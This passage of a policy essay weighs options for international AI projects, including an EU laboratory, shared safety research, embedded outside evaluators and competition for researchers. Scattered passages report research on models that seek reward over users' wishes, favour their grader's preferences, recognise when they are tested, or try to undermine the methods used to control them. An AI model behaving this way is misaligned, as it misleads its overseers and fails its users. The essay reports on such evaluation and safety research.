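Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that even this plan had stalled by November 2026. That is also a problem for EFAI, because CFG expected EFAI's researchers to get much of their compute from the gigafactories.

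### Public money for rival teams

Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, makes researchers compete for public funds. In July 2026, it selected ten teams for its Next Frontier AI Challenge from applicants in more than 30 countries, according to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026). Three are in Germany, two each in Britain, France and Switzerland, and one in Italy. Each team gets up to €3 million for the first stage. Up to six will then receive another €8 million each, and up to three of those will receive a further €15.5 million each. The programme costs €125 million and lasts two years.

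SPRIND required each team to propose something that promised at least a tenfold improvement in an important respect, such as the amount of data or energy a system needs. Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's challenges, says that anyone who copies what the leading laboratories did five years ago will end up "five years behind". One team trains models on the internal numbers of other neural networks instead of on text. Others are trying to build systems that keep learning after their initial training.

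A contest has some advantages over a shared laboratory. The governments do not have to agree on a site or on a single theory of how to improve AI, and a weak team loses its funding instead of keeping it for a decade. SPRIND's teams started work in the month it announced them, whereas EFAI took more than a year to launch. The founders also keep ownership of their companies, since SPRIND takes no shares in return for its grants.

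Several founders previously built AI at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. This is better evidence than a list of supporters, because these people are doing the work in Europe. However, SPRIND is praising its own programme and says only "several", and some founders may have left their old employers well before it offered them anything. They also came to start companies, so their choice is little evidence of whether they would have accepted a salaried post in a public laboratory.

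SPRIND plans to help the challenge's three winners raise up to €1 billion each to become internationally competitive AI laboratories. The result would be separate competitors rather than a shared project. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the challenge, would like Europe to have thirty such large bets, which would give European researchers more employers to choose from and add more entrants to the race.

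### One more racer?

Critics can object that members of a bloc laboratory keep out the countries whose rivalry they fear, and then use public money to build more capable AI. In some formal models of AI racing, each additional competitor makes an accident more likely.

European politicians have done little to calm this worry. At the close of the Paris conference, President Emmanuel Macron said, "We can win this race and we want to win this race." He was speaking about European AI in general, and the eight companies that pledged there to work together, including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, are separate from EFAI. But the same governments are paying for EFAI and will have to explain to voters what they got for the money.

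CFG's Pataki and Reddel similarly warned that this might be the EU's last chance to catch up with foreign developers. The blueprint requires a laboratory that could one day advance the most capable systems in the world, even if it did not at first. Some advocates speak of an "Airbus for AI", which may be a more candid comparison than CERN, since European countries backed Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers.

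Even EFAI would be too large for the strictest opponents of racing. If each of its chips performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run that used only 1 per cent of a year's chip time would exceed the limit in the MAGIC plan.

Supporters of a bloc laboratory reply that it would pursue a different kind of research. The Élysée announcement describes EFAI's research as going beyond large language models, the text-based systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The founders have also changed "Frontier" in its name to "Future", which may mean they don't want to catch up with the leading models. A laboratory studying robots, for example, puts less pressure on OpenAI than one about to release a better chatbot.

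This works as long as the new direction does not succeed too well. In an interview with SPRIND about its challenge, Markus Wulfmeier described a real breakthrough as one that "forces leading labs to update their assumptions". His examples include a tenfold gain in compute efficiency. If a European laboratory published a method that achieved this, the leading companies would gain most from it because they have the most chips.

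Research on reliability is a better answer to the objection. CFG would reserve at least a quarter of its laboratory's compute and staff spending for foundational work, such as studying how models reach their decisions and designing systems with mathematical limits on what they can do. Racers that copied this work might become safer. Some of it would also make their products more useful, and so more profitable to develop quickly, but the trade-off looks much better than if they copied a cheaper way to train models. The objection therefore depends a good deal on how the rest would be spent. CFG's plan includes large general models, scientific and industrial applications, and new hardware.

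Openness is another common reply. A laboratory that publishes its results cannot build up a secret lead, so other countries have less reason to fear it. But publishing also gives those results to the rivals that its members excluded, which is awkward for governments that pooled their money for the sake of sovereignty. Those governments would be under most pressure to stop publishing when a result was valuable enough to alarm a competitor, which is when rivals would most need reassurance. CFG's plan to restrict dangerous models would also limit publication in such cases.

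CFG also argues that a non-profit would escape the pressure to "release or perish" that leading companies face from commercial competition and the contest between the United States and China. That seems right for the first few years, because the laboratory would have no customers to lose to a competitor. But the founders want to hand promising projects over to private investors later, and the resulting companies will have customers and competitors, just as OpenAI does now, though it too began as a non-profit.

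The last reply is about bargaining power. CFG says that European leaders will struggle to shape AI from the outside, as they already struggle to oversee companies based mostly elsewhere. A government with its own capable models could support an international slowdown without worrying that a foreign supplier would cut it off in retaliation. It would also employ people who had trained large models and could tell whether a company's safety claims made sense.

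A modest laboratory could provide the expertise. But to gain real leverage over the US or Chinese government, a bloc would have to build models good enough for those governments to care about, and it would then have joined the race. Its members might still use their position to press for restraint, but they would be asking the public to fund a competitor in return for later restraint, and EFAI's published aims don't commit them to restraint.

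### Whether such a laboratory can keep up

Many sceptics think that a European laboratory is too weak to race at all. *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Max Junestrand, who runs a company that makes AI software for lawyers, argues against building one. A company like his can buy whichever model is best, so dependence on foreign suppliers may trouble him less than it troubles a defence ministry. But the funding gap supports his argument. The Good Lobby, an advocacy group that wrote a legal analysis for CFG, estimates that the four largest American cloud companies will make about $725 billion in capital investments in 2026. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI from public and private sources over several years.

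CFG's own figures are discouraging. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, and it says the cost of developing one grows 3.5 times a year. EFAI will open in 2027 with a little over a billion euros in all. If costs kept rising at that rate, a sum that paid for an entire frontier model in the laboratory's first year would pay for less than 1 per cent of one in its fifth.

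CFG concluded that the developer with the most money does not always win. Its best example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a strong model in early 2025 with relatively few resources. Chinese companies have since stayed fairly close to the leaders. But DeepSeek was an established company with an experienced team, and EFAI has yet to open. A new laboratory needs credibility with the researchers it hopes to recruit as much as it needs capital, according to SPRIND's interview with Wulfmeier.

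On its present budget, EFAI is very unlikely to become a serious competitor in large language models, so the fear of adding another lab to the race applies much more to the laboratory CFG wanted than to the one governments have agreed to fund. EFAI's small size also limits which researchers it can draw from the leading firms. The founders of SPRIND's teams left large companies to try ideas that need less compute, and 11,400 chips may be enough for people like them. Hanneke, who trains frontier models, would have to change her line of research to work there.

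## Sharing safety research while development stays separate

A project that shared only safety research would not need a frontier-sized computer or an agreement about who may own the most capable AI. Supporters doubt that rivals will ever pool their most valuable work, but they think every developer is better off when its competitors know how to avoid accidents.

The United States acted on similar reasoning in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* AI safety research is rarely so easy to separate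 from work that rivals want to keep to themselves. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it sell better, so supporters of cooperation have to specify which parts rivals can share and who would do the work.

### The AI Safety Project

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an "AI Safety Project" to do this research on a large scale. They argue that companies may underfund safety research because it is a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays for it. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which may be why their plan would require fairly little of the companies. Brundage, a co-author, later argued for pooling development as well.

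The project would have a lot of compute, its own engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with the companies that make them. Ho and colleagues model it on CERN and on ITER, an international fusion experiment in France, but they don't require governments to run it, because much of the expertise is in companies and non-profits. They expected the American and British governments, the leading AI companies and some civil society groups to start it, and others to join later. The project would make its safety findings public. Members could jointly own any commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply, which would give more countries a reason to join. ITER is a discouraging model if speed matters, since Bucknall and colleagues report that it is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies may overtake it.

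Ho and colleagues hope that the project's prestige and resources would attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. If those people came from teams that make models more capable, the project would both help safety and slow the race. But it might mostly draw safety researchers away from the companies. To avoid that, Ho and colleagues suggest that these researchers keep their company jobs and take dual appointments or advisory roles in the project.

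A safety researcher with a joint post could spend two days a week at the project and three at her company. She would keep her colleagues and still see the newest models, and her employer would have little reason to object. But nobody would have left a racing company. Even if the project offered such posts to engineers like Hanneke, they would still spend most of the week training their firms' models.

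The companies might also refuse to give the project their models. The models could be stolen, and even someone who can only send a model questions might use the answers to train an imitation. Ho and colleagues would restrict membership, divide up sensitive information, and give each team only the access it needs. A team that designs tests for dangerous abilities, for example, can often work through an online interface. Ho and colleagues leave open whether these measures would be enough and whether the project would be the best use of scarce experts.

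### Which topics rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues list four ways in which joint safety research could harm a country that takes part. It could make AI more capable everywhere. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, researchers studying how well an AI system could attack a country's digital infrastructure have to learn where that infrastructure is weak. Finally, a partner could act in bad faith, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

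| Area | What rivals would work on | A main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check claims about AI, such as how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware or security |
| Protocols | Common rules and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident | A country bends the rules to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared software and computers for safety experiments | A partner uses them to build more capable or harmful systems |
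| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Protocols mostly record what all parties already know, and verification usually confirms a claim instead of discovering something new. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the others would see. A similar device for AI might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing what the developer was training. Rivals who built such a device together would worry about backdoors, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in public and paying people to find flaws.

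Evaluations are riskier to share because a good tester tries to find the most a model can do. Researchers discovered that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Evaluators use the instruction to measure a model's upper limit, and some developers have built it into their products. Rivals could more comfortably share tests for false or biased statements than tests of hacking skill.

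This comparison is based on reasoning about each area, not on data about how often past cooperation led to leaks. Bucknall and colleagues also don't assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Protocols may be easy to share partly because they require so little. For example, two governments can agree on what counts as an incident without any researcher changing jobs.

American and Chinese scientists already collaborate on AI safety. In the data that Bucknall and colleagues used, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American safety researchers and has stayed ahead since, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

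A larger group has tried to agree on what to study. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) drew on a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They look for "areas of mutual interest", findings that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Their first example is risk thresholds, such as the point at which a model gives hackers so much help that its developer must act. A company loses little by telling a competitor where it sets that threshold. But regulators can ground Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and AI companies have no equally strict supervisor.

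The group met again in May 2026, with 13 countries present. Contributors to the new edition worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of the resulting work often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". It is impressive that people from so many competing companies put their names to one research agenda. But the 2025 contributors stated that they spoke only for themselves, and an agenda does not oblige any company to do the research or share the results.

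### Government institutes and a common fund

Government AI institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. According to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members met in Seoul in July 2026 alongside a large machine learning conference, compared their methods for testing AI agents, and completed their first guide to good practice.

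The British and American institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and the network used British and Singaporean software in a pilot testing exercise. The institutes work mainly on evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. They can cooperate on them partly because most of the network's members are friendly with one another. Chinese companies and universities help to write the Singapore agenda, which sets research priorities, but China does not belong to the network that tests models.

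The AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, a joint fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon. In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million and Microsoft joined, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Competitors are paying for research that none of them will own alone, although the sums are small for companies of their size.

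The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million fund averages £450,000 per project, and some projects also get compute. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might constrain an AI system. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, is working with Surya Ganguli on making the results of training easier to predict.

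Ho and colleagues hoped to attract newcomers like these, and the fund reached them without asking anyone to move. The number of applications suggests that a shortage of money keeps many academics out of the field, but we can't infer much from it about the people who train frontier models.

The funding is also irregular. When the AI Security Institute announced the grants, it said the next round would open in the summer of 2026. It later wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. A physicist might take up alignment for one grant but will probably go back to physics if she can't count on another.

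### Outside researchers inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside safety researchers work in their offices. Six people from the non-profit METR now have roughly the same access at Anthropic as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all the evidence about its safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. But METR can see the evidence and publish its own conclusions.

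Anthropic gave the METR team laptops and encouraged its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. The company cannot veto a report. It can demand redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These are good terms. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably stop inviting it.

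In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for signs that a model tries to undermine the methods for controlling it or its successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation.

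OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access in September. The programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but he agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. However, Apollo secured the right to disclose publicly the limits on its work, so readers of its reports should be able to judge how much access it had.

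Embedded assessment sends researchers into the companies instead of trying to bring them out, as a shared laboratory does, but it can still spread knowledge between rivals. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can notice when one has solved a problem that the other still has, although confidentiality will limit what it can pass on.

Researchers at competing companies also write papers together without setting up a new institution. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Californian safety group Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why certain traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in every setting. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model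 tries to work out what will earn a high score and does that, whatever its users wanted.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, had proposed a similar hypothesis using a deliberately simple model of training. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it took for reward-seeking to prevail, and the boundary between prevailing and not was nearly straight on logarithmic axes. Apollo and OpenAI had also found in experiments that models can come to favour their grader's preferences over their users' instructions as training goes on.

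Every frontier company uses reinforcement learning, so all of them could benefit from a theory of when it goes wrong, and they can share that theory without sharing their models. The joint paper shows that staff of two competitors can work on a common problem while both companies keep competing. However, the organisations involved were all American or British, and theory is one of the easier things to share.

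### One site or a network

European researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether a shared project needs a shared building. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, wanted to link existing laboratories and add a central hub with computers on the scale of a large technology company's. The hub would have no permanent scientific staff. Researchers would work there for a limited time, then take what they learned back to their own institutions.

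ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, began in the same year and relied more on a network of strong groups at existing universities and institutes. Its members run joint programmes, and many of its doctoral students have supervisors in two countries. The two groups also differ in scope, as ELLIS concentrates on machine learning while CLAIRE covers all of AI. They now differ less in structure because ELLIS has institutes of its own, including the one in Tübingen that helped to found KE:SAI.

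The same choice arises for a safety project, although neither group had one particularly in mind. Ho and colleagues favour a single institution because they expect information to flow more freely in a close community with a common purpose. Bucknall and colleagues write that governments could also use a shared computing centre to test verification devices on a machine they all own before trusting those devices in one another's data centres.

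A network is quicker to start than a single centre and lets people keep their jobs. It also protects the variety of approaches that Hausenloy and colleagues feared a single centre would lose. Its weakness is in handling sensitive material, since a company that hesitates to let one laboratory hold its model will not want several to have copies. A network therefore seems better for theory, protocols and most academic research, and a single secure site for work that requires the models themselves, which at present means a company's own offices.

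### What critics expect to go wrong

Some critics fear that safety research will speed up the race it is supposed to make less dangerous. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more useful. This problem arises even in the Alignment Project, where Silverstein and Ganguli want to make training more predictable but will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance.

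Supporters can reply that the danger varies greatly by topic. For example, a device that measures how much compute a developer has used does not make anyone's model more capable. A shared fund can also leave the profitable kinds of safety research to companies, which have a strong incentive to pay for them, and spend its money on the rest. These points answer most of the objection, but the fund would have to turn down good research when it is too commercially useful.

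The complaint that the companies will keep racing is harder to answer. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, asked whether spending on safety could keep pace with the industry's growth. The project's £27 million is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average day in the first half of 2026. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods are "not enough" without stronger incentives to use them. A company that skips an existing test because a competitor is about to release a model may also skip a better one.

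Shared research could reduce the temptation to skip safety work by making that work quicker. A test that takes an hour is easier to keep in the schedule than one that takes a month. But a company with better safeguards may feel free to develop AI faster, which could leave the overall danger much as it was.

If the United States and China have to slow AI development together, as Lifland argues, each will want proof that the other has done so. Their scientists could jointly develop ways to verify this. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to check nuclear tests. It helped the two governments make progress on arms control. Shared verification research would not slow the race by itself, but it would remove one of the better excuses for refusing to slow down. The technology still needs a lot of work, and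 having it ready will not persuade governments to sign an agreement they don't want.

The last complaint is that a shared institute would draw safety staff away from the companies. Apollo Research argues that safety researchers need to be close to development. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before its release, and many depend on the company's procedures. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on finished models could not have caught that year's incident at Hugging Face, because the problem began much earlier.

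Joint posts and embedded assessors keep safety researchers close to the models, and a fund can avoid drawing them away by recruiting from economics and physics. But assessors are scarce too. The six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff in the summer of 2026, and METR also has to cover OpenAI. Ho and colleagues expect the conflict to ease if safety practice becomes routine and separates from research, as it has in older industries. A company would then keep the people who carry out the checks, and those who invent new ones could work elsewhere.

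## Competing for researchers as a national asset

A government can also respond to the shortage of AI researchers by trying to get more of them than its rivals have. The argument for doing so is that frontier AI will decide which countries are powerful, that the work of the few people who can build it determines who leads, and that rivals will not hold back, whatever anyone else does. On this view, a state should attract foreign researchers, train more of its own, and keep both.

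### The case for competing

American and Chinese leaders both talk about AI as a contest. The American government's AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. In April of that year, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that it was important for China to achieve superiority in AI (CSET, 2025, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*). He also wanted AI education at all levels, to keep producing talent (CSIS, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*). The state newspaper China Daily's report on the meeting listed a "first-mover advantage" among the country's aims (Cao, 2025, *Xi urges sound AI advancement*). But Xi also called for new AI laws and risk monitoring, so the speech is weak evidence that China would sacrifice safety to be first.

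*Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) argues that American policy has concentrated on chips and neglected people. Zegart and Johnston, of Stanford University, examined the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote five papers for the Chinese company DeepSeek. More than half of those whose careers they could trace had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and most of those with American experience had gone back to China. They concluded that export controls and spending on compute could not protect the American lead by themselves. They want the United States to "compete much more aggressively" for the world's best researchers and to improve science and mathematics teaching in its schools.

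A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, which covers 356 DeepSeek authors, distinguishes two problems for the United States. American institutions train researchers who leave, and China now produces frontier researchers who never go to America. The evidence for the second problem is better, because a list of DeepSeek's authors omits Chinese students who stayed in America to work for companies like Google, and so will always make the United States look bad at keeping people. The list is a fairer test of whether a Chinese company can rely on people trained at home, and DeepSeek largely could. Even so, only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Foreign experience may matter more at the top of a research team than in the middle.

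### The means of competing

Visas are the most obvious tool for attracting researchers. Foreign graduates of American universities can work for a time under optional practical training, and an employer can then sponsor them for an H-1B, a temporary visa for specialised jobs. The Trump administration proposed ending "duration of status", the rule that lets most foreign students stay until they finish their studies. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, criticised the administration for seeming indifferent to how its immigration measures affect the supply of AI talent. China has introduced a K visa for foreigners who want to start a business or join its research system.

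Talent programmes go further by finding people jobs. China plans hubs in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen that would help foreigners set up companies or join government and corporate laboratories. It also offers generous research grants but has struggled to recruit foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

Governments can also stop people from moving. They can refuse students from a rival country, forbid companies to hire them for sensitive work, or keep their own experts from travelling. An analyst interviewed for CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) expected that famous researchers and founders would keep crossing borders, but that students and mid-career engineers would find it harder. He thought the main loss would be tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working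 together. That is only a forecast, but tacit knowledge is a large part of why frontier researchers are scarce.

### Shutting people out or drawing them in

Under the restrictive version of this policy, a state tries to keep researchers and their knowledge from its rival. Supporters fear that foreign researchers will steal secrets, hide payments from another government, or take home what they have learned. Under the open version, a state tries to be the more attractive employer. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council told a Senate committee, "Let's steal their best engineers," the South China Morning Post reported. She thought the United States could make Chinese scientists feel safer than Beijing could.

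Many people hold a position in between. Anna Puglisi, a former American counterintelligence official, told a National Academies meeting that scientific collaboration depends on transparency and reciprocity, and that China always works in its own interests. But she did not want to cut off all collaboration.

In March 2026 the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, published *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026), a detailed case for openness which argues that restriction harms the United States more than China. Simon describes a "capture effect" in which American universities attract able Chinese students, who write code, run experiments and teach undergraduates while they study. Many then stay for their most productive years, and those who go home leave behind papers, patents and software. If the United States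 turned these people away, it would have to pay to replace their work, and Simon sees little sign of such spending. China would also have more reason to build up its own laboratories, where American scientists could see less of the work.

The first half of this argument is convincing. Most Chinese students who earn American doctorates in science and engineering have stayed for at least five years, so the United States has clearly gained a great deal from them. The comparison with China is less well supported. Simon accepts that limiting access may weaken China, but he does not estimate by how much, and most of his evidence is about science and engineering in general. A supporter of restriction can reply that averages don't matter in a race, because a single engineer taking home a method that saves a rival a year might outweigh the work of hundreds who stay.

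Restrictions aimed at such an engineer can easily harm everyone else. Between 2018 and 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative against economic espionage and technology transfer. Simon cites an MIT Technology Review count of at least 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. Of the defendants, 88 per cent were of Chinese ancestry. By 2021, about a third of the cases had led to convictions. This is good evidence that the programme was badly targeted, though a narrower one might do better.

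Simon's alternative, "smart openness", would leave education and basic research open by default and screen individual projects in sensitive areas, such as AI for military use. A Quincy Institute follow-up sorts collaborations into green, yellow and red, and rules out the red ones, which pose a high security risk. Frontier AI is hard to classify this way because the same model can help a biologist and an army, so a cautious official could mark most of the field red.

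The findings about DeepSeek are evidence against relying on visa restrictions, because American visa rules cannot hold back researchers who never apply for a visa. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, interprets the Hoover update similarly. Restrictions might still have slowed DeepSeek's core team, whose members more often had experience abroad.

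### Whether racing serves a state's interest

A state might recruit AI researchers to race to AGI, or for the more ordinary aim of being prosperous and well defended. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object only to the race. They accept many of its supporters' assumptions and argue that racing would still be a mistake for a purely selfish state. They revise, in three steps, the payoffs for a state with one rival. They use higher numbers for better outcomes and intend only the order to matter.

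| Stage of the argument | Neither races | The state races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, racing pays whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma again.

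The second row reflects several possible catastrophes. People could lose control of AI, criminals or dictators could misuse it, and a country that feared domination could start a war to prevent it. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first danger. A race would also weaken safety research. If AI developed twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models. A test that revealed a danger would also be of little use if the developer felt unable to stop.

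Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so going slowly would delay their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this may be true of technical research. But governments also need time to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and more advanced models would not speed that up much.

The third row covers doubts about whether frontier AI decides national power. Being first may not be enough to dominate a rival who is only slightly behind, and the rival could also steal the leader's model or attack its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would keep out the most capable states. A supporter of racing can answer that AI will soon speed up AI research and turn a small lead into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum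 reply that such rapid progress would also make a loss of human control more likely. Even if models can be stolen, researchers keep some strategic value, because a thief needs skilled people to use and improve a stolen model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this point, which is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. In the third row, a state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a cautious government would still race.

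Their case therefore depends on the last row, where the benefits of cooperation raise the value of mutual restraint to 5. Each state now does best by doing what the other does, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. If the numbers were exact, a state should hold back whenever it thought the chance of its rival racing was below two-thirds. A supporter of racing will object that 0 is far too high a score for living under a dictatorship that dominates the world. If that outcome scored −5, the threshold would fall to a quarter. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race between both countries scored lower than a rival's victory, a state should hold back even if its rival was certain to race.

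Much therefore depends on how likely the rival is to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that no state is certain to race, and that if one holds back, the other is less likely to race. In 2025 they saw several signs that no race to AGI had begun, including that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. That sign has weakened because the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. By this measure, a government that closes its borders to a rival's researchers makes it look more as if a race has begun.

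They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. A supporter can reply that governments never have certainty and that training researchers takes years, so a state that waited for proof would start too late. This is a good argument for schools, universities and visas, which a government can treat as insurance without rushing to finish any model. However, a rival may mistake these measures for preparation to race.

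Some people want to race for the sake of safety. Rendall and colleagues discuss a 2024 argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to make AI safe. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it delayed training its next model. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that the US government would use its lead for safety. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

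### What the two camps can agree on

Even if the case for racing fails, a state still needs AI researchers to run hospitals' AI systems, check companies' safety claims, and verify any agreement with a rival. Much of the programme that Zegart and Johnston recommend would therefore suit supporters of shared projects.

Both camps should want quick, predictable visas, because a Swiss hub or a European laboratory has to bring people across borders just as an American company does. Both should also want more public compute. In a discussion for the Hoover Institution, Zegart and her colleague Elizabeth Economy recommended a national computing infrastructure for universities and stronger partnerships with allies. A professor with access to a good public computer has less reason to leave for a company, and allies who already share computers could more easily found a bloc laboratory. Both camps can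 also support shared safety research. Rendall and colleagues argue that even a country working alone should give away what it learns about keeping AI under control.

The camps disagree about what the researchers are for. Hart's policy succeeds if an engineer leaves DeepSeek for OpenAI, but that engineer has only changed sides in the race. Supporters of a shared project get what they want if Hanneke, the engineer in San Francisco, leaves her firm for a public institute in Geneva. An American official who sees her as a national asset would count that as a loss. The official might happily pay for a public computer and still refuse to let Chinese researchers use it.

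Smart openness would not remove this conflict, because an international laboratory for frontier models would do the work that Simon wants to screen most carefully. Successful poaching could make the conflict worse. A government that keeps losing engineers to its rival has a reason to ban them from traveling abroad, which would also keep them from joining a neutral laboratory.

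## Movement between universities, firms and public institutes

Each of the four positions assumes something about how easily AI researchers change employers. Researchers usually move from universities to companies, and economists now have good data on these moves. To draw people out of the race, a public laboratory needs to hire them from companies, and moves in that direction are rarer and harder to trace.

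### From universities to industry

In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. They matched the names and affiliations on scientific papers to US Census Bureau employment records, which give each person's employer and earnings every quarter. They counted someone as an AI researcher if that person had published more on AI or a closely related topic than in any other field. Many earlier studies relied on the affiliations printed on papers, so they lost track of people who stopped publishing, as researchers who join companies often do. The employment records still include these people.

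The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. The share of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 per cent to 3.4 per cent over the 2010s and early 2020s. At 2.2 per cent a year, a fifth of a group of academics would leave within ten years, and at 3.4 per cent, 29 per cent would. About 70 per cent of those who left were still in industry five years later. The other 30 per cent did not necessarily return to a university, since some may have emigrated, retired or become self-employed.

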